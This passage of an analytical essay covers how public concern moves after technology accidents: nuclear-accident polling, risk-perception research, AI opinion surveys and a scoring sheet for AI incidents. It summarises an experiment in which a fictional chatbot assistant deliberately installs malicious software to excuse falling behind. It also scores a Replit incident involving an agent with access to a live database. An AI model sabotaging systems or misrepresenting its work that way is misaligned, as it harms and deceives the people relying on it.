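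That second paper compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful, and felt better about them. Risk had about a third as much weight as benefit in the experts' judgments and about half as much in the public's. In the German survey above, it had about 70% as much weight as benefit, so the exact ratio depends on the analysis. If these weights also apply when opinions change, news that raised perceived risk equally in both groups would lower the public's opinion of AI more than the experts'. Nobody has shown that they do, since the surveys compared scenarios at one point in time.

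The weights may not hold across countries either. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave the same scenarios to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit almost equal weight, at −0.46 and 0.48, while the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk, at 0.72 and −0.34. The Chinese participants were nonetheless more optimistic. Both samples were small and made up of people who were easy to recruit, so the results are a reason to measure each country separately but not much of a guide to either one.

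Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that the riskier people think a technology is, the less benefit they tend to see in it. In practice, however, high risk and high benefit often go together, because people avoid activities that are dangerous and have no benefit. They accept dangerous surgery, for example, because it can save their lives. People probably judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling about the technology. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found the same inverse relationship between the social risk and the social value that people saw in AI.

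In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Stephen Johnson tested this explanation by giving people information about the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who learned that a technology was more useful often came to see it as safer, though they had learned nothing about its safety.

An AI incident could therefore make AI seem less useful, even though its usefulness hasn't changed. Conversely, people who benefit from a chatbot every day could be inclined to play down its failures. This might be why the Italian workers saw so little risk in a tool they found so unfamiliar, although Carbone and colleagues didn't ask them about benefits. Nuclear power didn't have this protection, because its customers got the same electricity that a coal plant would have supplied and had little reason to feel grateful for the reactor.

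### How much the two dimensions explain

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued for years that the psychometric model succeeded largely because of averaging. Studies that averaged ratings across people before analysing them could explain up to about 80% of the variation in perceived risk. When Sjöberg analysed individuals' answers, the same kinds of ratings explained only about 20%. He also thought that some of that 20% came from questions about how severe the consequences were, which is close to asking about risk again.

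The Italian data show the effect on a small scale. Across the seven hazard averages in the table above, dread has a correlation of 0.75 with perceived risk. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so dread accounts for 56% of the differences between the hazards. Carbone and colleagues also compared the 300 people with one another on each hazard. Those correlations were between 0.26 and 0.47, so dread accounted for 7% to 22% of the differences between people, with the highest share for generative AI. Unfamiliarity had a correlation of −0.05 with perceived risk from AI, so it accounted for almost none of the differences between people.

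The usual reply to Sjöberg is that Slovic and colleagues wanted to explain why people in general fear reactors more than bicycles, not why one person fears reactors more than another does, and that averages are the right thing to study for that purpose. Measurement error also explains part of the gap between the correlations for averages and those for individuals. Someone who rates a risk 4 on a seven-point scale today might rate it 5 next week. These random errors cancel out in an average of 300 people but weaken any correlation between individuals' ratings. If 30% of the variation in each score were random error, a true correlation of 0.67 would appear as 0.47, and dread would account for 45% of the differences between people instead of the apparent 22%.

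I think both sides are right about the question they are each asking. A forecaster can use the averages to predict whether the public will find a grid failure more alarming than a chatbot's bad advice. But the averages don't show which people will be alarmed, and some of the outcomes that matter depend on that. For example, a campaign for a ban needs a few thousand very worried people more than a slight rise in the average.

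Other research suggests that some qualities don't always group the same way. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Risk Research*, used the nine standard measures to examine how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatality and the feeling of dread consistently went together, as did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

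Nobody has repeated this test with a range of AI uses, but there is good reason to expect the same problem. People can choose whether to use a chatbot, but not whether an employer's software screens their job application or an AI agent attacks the hospital that holds their records. If researchers average control ratings into the dread score, a deadly but avoidable use of AI can score the same as a milder one that nobody can avoid. They should report the control and voluntariness ratings separately for AI, at least until someone has tested where those ratings belong.

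### Has familiarity made people less worried?

If unfamiliarity increases fear, concern about AI should fall as people get used to it. We can check this roughly with polls from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

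| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly the whole rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when millions of people were first encountering AI through ChatGPT. The national figure has hardly moved since then, but concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The younger group is familiar with the technology, since most of them say they use chatbots.

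Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a less steady trend. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The drop by 2025 could have suggested that the public was getting used to AI, but it almost entirely reversed within a year. The share who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Here, too, opinion changed most among the young. The share of adults under 30 who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

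In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July 2026 survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This doesn't show that using AI makes people less worried about it, because people who dislike AI have an obvious reason not to use it. The comparison by age is also evidence against such an effect. Only 15% of adults under 30 had gone the month without using AI, compared with 34% of those over 65, yet the younger group was more likely to expect a negative effect (47% compared with 30%).

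In Pew's survey from the same summer, the over-65s were the *most* concerned age group. The results probably differ because Pew asked how people feel about AI in daily life, while Annenberg asked about its effect on the country over ten years. A retired person may well dislike talking to a machine at the bank without expecting AI to harm the economy. A forecast of public concern therefore needs to specify the survey question as well as the population.

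Wider use has not been enough to reduce concern, which is evidence against expecting fear of AI to fade on its own. But this is only a weak test of unfamiliarity as psychologists define it, because none of these polls asked whether AI seemed new, hard to observe or poorly understood. People can use a chatbot every day without learning how it works, and AI in 2026 can do much that AI in 2021 couldn't, so the technology may have stayed unfamiliar even as its users gained experience. Concern might also have risen further without the extra use.

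People may also be worried about job loss, a familiar harm that they understand well. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expect this within ten years. As with handguns and smoking, understanding how something could hurt them is no reason for people to fear it less.

These polls are still useful as a baseline for later ones, because Pew and Annenberg both finished their summer surveys before the AI break-ins of 2026 became public at the end of July. Pew's national figure has moved by one or two points a year since 2023, which is about what chance alone would produce, so a change probably has to be larger than that to be meaningful.

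Annenberg's expected-harm figure fell from 42% in February and March to 39% in June and July, but the margin of error on that change was almost five points either way. A five-point rise after an incident, the size of the example forecast earlier, would have been barely detectable. The center interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, and comparing each person's two answers cut the margin to less than four points. The shift was far larger on a more concrete question. Opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the same two surveys.

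## Scoring a particular incident

Baseline ratings of AI are the same for every incident in a given month, so they can't show which of two incidents will alarm people more. Death tolls are not much better as predictors. In January 1961 a small army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators, and the public took little notice. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time but alarmed the country. Americans were friendlier to nuclear power in 1961, and the army site was remote, but ranking the two accidents by deaths alone would have put them in the wrong order.

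### What an accident seems to foretell

Risk analysts have often modelled the social impact of an accident that kills N people as N raised to some power, α. If α is 1, one accident that kills a hundred people is as bad as a hundred accidents that kill one each. If α is 1.5, the single large accident is ten times as bad as the hundred small ones together. An α above 1 reflects people's special horror of disasters. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of deaths alone is adequate, because accidents are also signals of future trouble. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, so the formula puts its impact at zero whatever the value of α. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and more opposition for the whole industry.

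The three psychologists had tested the idea by asking 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. They wrote five to reveal little about the future, including a bus skidding off an icy road (27 deaths), two jumbo jets colliding on a runway (600) and a meteorite hitting a stadium (4,000). The other five suggested that worse might follow. These included a partial meltdown whose radiation stayed inside the plant (one death), botulism in a well-known brand of food (two) and a steering failure in a new model of car (three).

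The women rated how much suffering each accident caused, how widely the media should report it, how much effort should go into preventing another, and how worried they would feel over the next few days. Their ratings of suffering rose with the number of deaths. The other three ratings depended more on the accident's signal value, which is how much it seemed to reveal about future accidents. The sample was tiny, and the researchers had designed the accidents to bring out this contrast, so the study shows that signal value can outweigh deaths but not how often it does.

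Real air crashes show a similar pattern. In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Nobody grounded the 747, because nothing was wrong with the aircraft. In May 1979 an engine tore loose from a DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and 273 people died. American regulators grounded every DC-10 in the country for about five weeks. The DC-10 crash killed fewer than half as many people but gave much more reason to worry about future flights.

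Signal value is therefore a rough lay version of the earlier calculation for Three Mile Island, in which the least certain starting estimate rose the most. Unfamiliarity explained almost nothing about how risky the Italian workers found generative AI on an ordinary day, but it may matter after an incident, because people who don't understand a technology have little knowledge to weigh against the first bad news about it.

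### How the news travels

Signal value describes how people interpret an event, but most of them hear about it from someone else. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) used the term "social amplification" for how media, officials, groups and individuals raise or lower concern about an event as they pass on news of it. Lowering concern is also called attenuation.

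The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a report of contamination. Scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends then act as "amplification stations". Each station receives more information than it can use, picks out a part, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends on a new message. The message can change at each station both when somebody takes it in and when they retell it.

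Kasperson and colleagues proposed that four features of the information about an event matter most: how much of it there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images bring to mind. The information about Three Mile Island was plentiful, disputed, dramatic, and evocative.

A film had already given the public images of a nuclear accident before the one at Three Mile Island. *The China Syndrome*, which opened 12 days earlier, is about a near-meltdown and a power company's attempt to hide it. One character warns that such an accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. *Newsweek* used pictures from the film in its coverage of the real accident, and *Time* compared the plant spokesman's statements to the film's script. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later report called the film's effect on public perception "immeasurable", and there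 is no way to know how the public would have reacted without it.

In the first week, the accident took up about 40% of television evening news coverage, partly because little else was happening. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the quantity of reporting shaped the issue as well as describing it. Even balanced coverage may frighten people if there is enough of it, because a reassuring sentence doesn't necessarily cancel an alarming one. The physicist Alvin Weinberg observed that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

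The official accounts also conflicted. A vice president of the utility first said the accident was not serious, and a spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon said a meltdown was possible. On the third day Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but well over 100,000 left, and many of them later said confusing information was one of their reasons.

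Reports then emerged that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days and blow the top off the vessel. The bubble contained too little oxygen to explode, but the officials who raised the alarm took days to establish this. Walter Cronkite, the country's best-known newsreader, told viewers that the world had "never known a day quite like today".

President Carter's commission of inquiry thought the Three Mile Island accident deserved extensive coverage. It found that the public was badly served both because sources were confused and because reporters had a limited grasp of the technology. A forecaster should therefore look at what officials are saying as well as at the headlines.

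### From alarm to lawsuits and lost sales

People interpret news of an incident using mental shortcuts, their existing values and cues from the groups they belong to. Once a risk has become part of a political fight, positions harden. People also look for signs of what the event portends, which may have nothing to do with physical damage. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that people take a regulator's resignation "in conscience" as a sign that managers are hiding something, and a dispute between scientists as a sign that nobody understands the hazard. Reassurance can also backfire, because residents who hear an official explain that a contaminant is less dangerous than other everyday risks may conclude that the managers don't care about them.

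Some places and products acquire a stigma, a lasting bad image that makes people avoid them. Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, is the usual example.

These responses can do further harm through lower sales and property values, lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and new rules. This harm can extend to people who had no part in the accident. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption, including that of their cheese, fell by more than 25%.

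A response can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are by far the riskiest parts of running a reactor. A precaution may therefore do harm even when the worry behind it is reasonable, which matters for judging overreaction.

Public concern about a product's risks can fade while doubts about its benefits remain. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research on genetically modified food, in which heavy news coverage raised perceived risk and lowered perceived benefit. When coverage fell, perceived risk fell too, but perceived benefit was still low at least a year later. If people react to AI the same way, a poll that measured only perceived danger would show a full recovery even though people still doubted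 that the product was worth having.

### Does the framework predict anything?

The main test of the framework was *The social amplification of risk* (1992), a later paper with nearly the same title, by Ortwin Renn, William Burns and three colleagues. They compared the physical consequences, press coverage, public perception, public response, and social and economic effects of 128 hazard events. They measured physical consequences from casualty records and press coverage from a database of news articles. Students rated the events, and experts estimated the social and economic effects.

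Press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical consequences. But perceived risk and public mobilisation were more closely related to the number of people exposed to a hazard than to the number killed or injured. Signs of incompetent management also seemed to increase concern.

The result about exposure could be important for AI because a dangerous flaw in a popular chatbot exposes everyone who uses it, even if it harms only three of them. But Renn and colleagues found only correlations across past events, and they used experts' estimates of the wider effects rather than measured losses. Coverage and social impact could be linked because coverage causes the impact, because reporters follow events with a large impact, or because experts remember well-reported events as having mattered more.

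Critics object that the framework explains reactions only after they have happened. It attributes an uproar to amplification and the absence of one to attenuation, so neither outcome can count against it. In 1988 its creators said that only time would show whether it could predict particular reactions. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes the framework as "not a predictive theory of social outcomes" but still a useful way to organise evidence and suggest hypotheses.

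A related complaint is that nobody has said exactly what is being amplified. A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, says that "loudness" works as an everyday description but that risk analysis needs something more exact. "Amplified" also seems to imply that experts know the true size of a risk and that society distorts it. The 1988 paper rejected that distinction, yet it introduced the subject by asking why risks that experts consider minor cause so much concern. Choosing one outcome in advance, such as news stories per week, avoids much of this problem.

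In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) examined 271,854 American news articles published between 2000 and 2021. They searched for general words such as "harm" and "uncertainty", sorted the articles into seven categories, and looked for events that stood out from the usual risk news in each. Earlier studies had usually chosen an event and counted stories about it, which can make any event look important.

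Only 14 did, including Fukushima and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which killed seven astronauts in 2003. The 2009 swine flu pandemic did not, although it killed about 12,000 Americans. The comparison isn't quite fair, because *Columbia* had to stand out from other technology news, while swine flu was in a category that also contained COVID-19. Still, an accident that killed seven people dominated the risk news about technology.

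COVID-19 also reduced news coverage of some other dangers. Reporting on opioids and on women's health declined, even though risk coverage as a whole grew by 72%. An AI incident in the first week of a war or an epidemic would probably get much less attention than the same incident in a quiet news week like that of Three Mile Island, and a score based only on the incident can't account for this difference.

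### Serious harms that draw little notice

American opioid deaths rose for years before the country treated them as an emergency. According to a study that Kasperson, Webler and colleagues summarise, warning signs were growing well before 2011, but the public response remained muted. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt have also received less attention than their death tolls would suggest. These hazards kill people a few at a time, in familiar ways, and no single death reveals anything new. Some people also have reasons to ignore the risk, because they enjoy the activity or make money from it.

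Experts can limit attention to a danger before the public hears of it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that also reached the air from leaded petrol. The agency knew that petrol fumes were a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and groundwater because people were already worried about chemicals in them. From the start, the news media and the public heard about tainted food and water and nothing about the air.

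Forecasters can infer little from an incident's low score about how serious the underlying problem is. Suppose an AI system used by hundreds of hospitals recommends a slightly wrong dose, and one extra patient in 100,000 dies. With ten million patients a year, that is 100 extra deaths annually, but no doctor would see enough of them to notice a pattern. The public would probably hear about the deaths only if a researcher compared the records, and people would then react to the study and to any sign of a cover-up.

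People find a problem harder to ignore when they can see its victims. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicised warnings about human extinction, then rose in late August 2025 with news stories linking chatbots to suicides. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children did best and warnings about extinction did worst. The search data have no comparison group, and the researchers were looking for messages that would mobilise people. But both results fit the old finding that people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it.

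### How concern feeds on itself

An availability cascade is a loop in which talk about a danger leads to more talk. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) gave two reasons why it keeps going. People who know little about a subject reasonably take other people's worry as evidence, and people with private doubts may keep quiet to avoid looking callous, as a parent might when the danger is to children. Each person who speaks up makes the danger seem more real and silence more awkward. Campaigners and politicians can start a cascade deliberately, and reassurance can spread in the same way.

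An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why cascades are hard to forecast. A school with 100 parents introduces an AI tutor, and the tutor gives a child some bad advice. One parent will complain whatever anyone else does. Another will complain once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a parent who needs 99 others to go first. Each complaint triggers the next until all 100 parents have complained. A neighbouring school is the same except that the parent who needed one other person to go first now needs two, so the first parent complains and nobody joins in.

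On average, a parent at the first school needs 49.50 others to act first, compared with 49.51 at the second. No survey could detect that difference, yet one school has a revolt and the other has a single letter. Real parents are less rigid than this, and many other influences blur the result. Still, two incidents with identical scores can end very differently, so a forecast should give probabilities for a range of outcomes.

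Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a highly dreaded topic or a less dreaded one, then had each person pass a message to the next. The messages grew more negative as they were passed on, especially for the highly dreaded topic. Showing people the original information again did not correct this. The study is some of the best evidence that dread affects how news spreads as well as how people answer questionnaires. But each message went along a chain of people, whereas on social media thousands can read the original and argue about it.

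### Whether people blame all AI for one failure

The worst part of the Swiss contamination for the makers of the French cheese was that customers didn't distinguish between producers. AI companies could face the same problem. Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung (2023) tested this with failures of government algorithms. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 Americans, participants read about an AI system or a person making a mistake in work such as running a welfare programme. They then judged another AI system or another person doing a similar job. An AI's mistake lowered participants' opinion of the other AI more than a person's mistake lowered their opinion of the other person. Longoni and her colleagues called this algorithmic transference and attributed it to people assuming that algorithms resemble one another more than civil servants do.

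In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked whether the same thing happens with wrongdoing. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and kept working. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to behave immorally.

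| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Rise | Rise in standard deviations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 | 0.9 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 | 0.7 |

Both rises are large for a story of a few paragraphs. The rise was bigger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On this evidence, people generalise from one bad chatbot to others, and they do much the same with personal assistants. Across both groups, the sabotage accounted for about 13% of the variation in these ratings, 6% of the variation in how morally good people thought the group was, and 2% of the variation in how much moral concern they thought it deserved.

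The second experiment, with 684 people, made generalising harder by giving the assistant a name, Ezal, and asking participants to rate all AIs and all humans. One AI's sabotage still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but one human's sabotage had no significant effect on their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It may be fairly sensible, since people have met thousands of humans and one more story can hardly change their view of the species. Most people know far fewer AI systems, and copies of one model share its flaws.

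These two sets of experiments make it plausible that an incident at one company will hurt its competitors, but we can't use them to estimate how much. Participants read short stories and answered straight away, so any effect might be gone within a week. The second set also involved sabotage, and most software failures aren't deliberate. Finally, people who think worse of AI systems won't necessarily cancel a subscription or want a new law.

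People don't always blame the AI for an incident. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a risky decision by a human, an AI system or a corporation. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI least. Stuart and Kneer think people look for a human who can properly answer for the damage. An incident might therefore lower trust in all AI while people direct their anger, lawsuits and demands for punishment at one company, so a forecast should treat trust and blame as separate outcomes.

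### A scoring sheet

The sheet below turns these findings into five questions. Each gets 0, 1 or 2 points, and the two example columns use what the public could have known in the first week.

| Question | Full marks if | What supports it | Three Mile Island | Replit database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there visible victims? | The news shows identifiable people who died or were badly hurt | Search data on chatbot deaths; indirect | 1 | 1 |
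| Does the system seem out of control? | Operators can't stop it for hours or days | Dread ratings and message chains; indirect | 2 | 1 |
| Is the cause poorly understood? | Experts can't explain it or say whether it will recur | The ten-accident study; direct but tiny | 2 | 1 |
| Had anyone warned of it? | Managers ignored a specific warning | Mostly judgement | 1 | 1 |
| Do official accounts conflict? | Officials contradict each other about the danger | Three Mile Island; one case | 2 | 0 |
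| **Total** | | | **8** | **4** |

Three Mile Island gets one point for victims because television showed frightened families leaving home, although nobody had died. Its score for warnings would have risen to 2 after the investigations. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked for clearer instructions to operators, but operators never received them. The public learned this only from the investigations, so a forecaster should rescore an incident whenever an inquiry publishes its findings.

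The question about warnings has the weakest support. It is plausible because incompetent management has been found to increase concern, but no study here isolates the effect of an ignored warning. The evidence for exposure is stronger than the evidence for any count of victims, so the number of people exposed belongs beside the total score. For Replit, that might mean everyone who had given a similar agent access to a live database.

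Weighting the five questions equally is also a judgement, because nobody has fitted them to a large set of AI incidents. Some of the questions overlap, since a poorly understood system will often seem out of control as well. The totals can only rank incidents and help a forecaster choose past events to compare them with, so an 8 does not mean twice as much public concern as a 4.

Anyone scoring Three Mile Island today knows how the public reacted, and may give it high marks for that reason. Its score of 8 is therefore not evidence that the sheet works. For a fair test, two people should score each new incident independently within a day or two, before any polls appear, and keep the scores even if the public soon forgets the incident.

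## How far opinion moved after three nuclear accidents

The scoring sheet can help us judge which past accidents a new incident resembles. To turn that comparison into a forecast, we need base rates for how far opinion first moved and how much of that shift lasted. Nuclear power is an unusually good source because pollsters were already asking about it before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But they asked different questions, and the wording can affect the answers more than the accident does.

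Some figures below are percentages for or against nuclear power, and others are leads, meaning the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. If 10 in every 100 people switch from supporting reactors to opposing them, support falls by 10 points but the lead falls by 20. If 10 in every 100 people go from undecided to opposed instead, the lead falls by 10 points and support doesn't change.

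### Three Mile Island

The American pollster Harris regularly asked whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, puts the supporters' lead at 26 points before the accident and one point shortly after it. By August 1979 the lead was back to 19 points, a recovery of nearly three quarters of the loss. President Carter's commission published its findings in late October, and opponents moved ahead in two polls that autumn. In January 1980, nine months after the accident, supporters led by 12 points, so just over half of the loss remained.

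The accident barely changed the answers to some other questions. The share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose from 28% to 30%. Opposition to having a plant in one's own community was already 56% in October 1978, and it hardly changed either. Across the polls that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how firmly the question assured people the plants would be safe. A forecast that "support for nuclear power" would fall by ten points could have been right or badly wrong, depending on which poll question was used to test it.

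Polls are also easy to mix up. Some accounts put support before the accident at about 60%, opposition at 30% and the undecided at over 20%, which adds up to more than 100%, probably because the numbers come from different polling series. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 Cambridge Reports poll that found 48% for new plants and 31% against, which leaves 21% undecided. PR Newswire's *Recent Crisis in Japan Has Had Little Impact on Americans' Views* reports that Harris found supporters outnumbering opponents by two to one in October 1978, and by 47% to 45% after the accident. Supporters had outnumbered opponents by three to one a few years earlier, so opinion was already turning against nuclear power before the accident.

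In *Nuclear Power and the Public*, Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981) screened about 230 American surveys conducted up to June 1981. By then, supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by an average of 5 to 10 percentage points. The national average doesn't show how men and women differed. Men's attitudes had almost returned to where they were before the Three Mile Island accident, but women's had moved much further and had not recovered after two years.

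The accident affected opinion less in other countries. In *Public responses to Chernobyl*, the sociologist Ortwin Renn reports that opposition rose only briefly in West Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia, and that confidence returned within a year. In West Germany, confidence ended up higher than before the accident, which Renn attributes to the Iran crisis of 1979. Spaniards and Italians, many of whom had been undecided, became more sceptical and stayed that way.

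### Chernobyl

Hohenemser and Renn (1988), in *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*, compared polls from 11 countries on whether to develop nuclear power further. After Chernobyl, opposition rose in all of them, by about 30 percentage points or more in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, 12 in France and 6 in the United States. A year later, opposition had fallen in every country but was still above its earlier level, with almost half of the increase remaining.

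Britain gives the clearest comparison because pollsters asked the same question in March 1986, the month before the Chernobyl accident, and again in May. Renn reports that support for generating more nuclear power fell from 34% to 18%, while the share who wanted no new stations, or wanted the existing ones closed, rose from 53% to 75%. West German support fell further, from 52% to 29%, but the earlier poll dates from 1982, so some of that fall may have come before the accident. The British figure also depends on the question, since Hohenemser and Renn put opposition before the accident at 65%, 12 points higher than the March poll.

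In the United States, Chernobyl seems to have strengthened the doubts left by Three Mile Island. Support for building more plants fell from 61% in the mid-1970s to 19% in May 1986, according to the polling firm Langer Research (2011). The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes Americans as ambivalent after the first accident and firmly opposed after the second, with little change for years afterwards. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it.

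People's opinions changed more than their behaviour did. In a West German survey of 1,965 people, only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, yet more than 70% wanted to ban nuclear energy or at least freeze it. Renn thinks that contradictory official advice confused many people, who did little to protect themselves and directed their frustration at the technology.

### Fukushima

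Within a month of the Fukushima accident, the polling network WIN-Gallup asked people around the world whether they favoured nuclear energy and whether they had favoured it before the earthquake. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 countries. They excluded Japan, as well as Morocco, where support had apparently risen by 20 points. Overall, support fell from 51% to 46.5%. The falls ranged from one point in Colombia to 19 in Iraq, and support in Spain didn't change.

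Other pollsters asked the same question years apart. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) compares 2005 with the summer after the Fukushima accident. Opposition to new reactors rose from 73% to 90% in Germany, from 66% to 83% in France and from 51% to 82% in Mexico. In Japan it rose only from 76% to 84%, partly because most people there already opposed them. Support for new reactors rose slightly in Britain, from 33% to 37%, and stayed at about 40% in the United States. Harris, however, found that American support fell. PR News' *Following Japan's Crises, American Public Is Divided* reports that supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by 49% to 32% three years before the accident and by 41% to 39% two weeks after it.

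*The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) makes the broadest comparison of the three accidents, using polls that the psychologist Martin Bauer had collected over 25 years. The median national shift was −0.109 after Three Mile Island (11 countries), −0.333 after Chernobyl (17) and −0.165 after Fukushima (32). These are probably changes in supporters' lead over opponents, so −0.333 means a fall of 33 points. That is a plausible median, since the lead fell by 38 points in Britain and 46 in West Germany after Chernobyl. If the figures were changes in the share of people supporting nuclear power, the typical country would have reacted more strongly than either Britain or West Germany.

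The table collects the main figures.

| Accident | Question and sample | Before | Just after | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | US, lead for building more plants, national polls | +26 | +1 | +12 after nine months | Resources |
| Chernobyl | Yugoslavia, opposed to nuclear energy | 42% | 78% after three months | 66% after a year | Hohenemser and Renn |
| Chernobyl | US, opposed to developing nuclear power | 43% | 49% | – | Hohenemser and Renn |
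| Chernobyl | Britain, for more nuclear generation | 34% | 18% | – | Renn |
| Chernobyl | West Germany, for the national nuclear programme | 52% (in 1982) | 29% | Under 40% after a year | Renn |
| Fukushima | 41 countries, for nuclear electricity, 23,331 people | 51% (recalled) | 46.5% | – | Latré and colleagues |
| Fukushima | US, for building more plants | 49% (in 2008) | 41% | – | PR News |
| Fukushima | Germany, against new plants, 1,013 people in 2011 | 73% (in 2005) | 90% | – | GlobeScan |
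| Fukushima | Japan, against new plants, 1,673 people in 2011 | 76% (in 2005) | 84% | – | GlobeScan |

The column for later opinion is mostly empty because much of the polling was done for the news. Pollsters have less reason to repeat a question about an accident once news coverage of it fades.

### Following the same people

Most of these figures compare separate samples. A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, gives better evidence for two reasons.

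The first is precision. If two polls each survey a different 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change in support between them is about 4.4 points either way. If the same 1,000 people answer both times, and their two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the margin shrinks to about two points because much of the error from who happened to be sampled cancels out.

A panel also shows which people changed their minds. If support falls from 60% to 50%, a tenth of the public may have turned against nuclear power, or 25% may have turned against it while 15% began to support it. Separate polls would give the same results in both cases, but in the second case opinion is much less settled and could easily shift again. But people drop out of panels, and repeated interviews may make the rest think about the subject more than they otherwise would.

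Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland by post in autumn 2010, immediately after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and again that October. Acceptance fell moderately on average. People's answers in the three surveys were highly correlated, so those who had liked nuclear power most before the accident generally still liked it most afterwards.

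Results from a Dutch panel were less reassuring. Verplanken's *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports surveys taken two months before the accident and one, six and 19 months after it. Attitudes were more hostile after one month and had softened by six, but at 19 months they were more hostile than in any earlier round. Extrapolating from the first three rounds would have led a forecaster to expect further softening.

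The Dutch National Election Study happened to interview voters before and after the accident, and its results support a lasting change. Good Authority's *Nuclear Accidents and Support for Nuclear Power* reports that average opinion swung sharply against new plants and stayed there for about a decade. This is a reason to be careful with the common summary that accidents have only temporary effects. Latré and colleagues repeat that summary, citing de Boer and Catsburg's 1988 report on polls and the Dutch panel, but the panel's last round is evidence against it.

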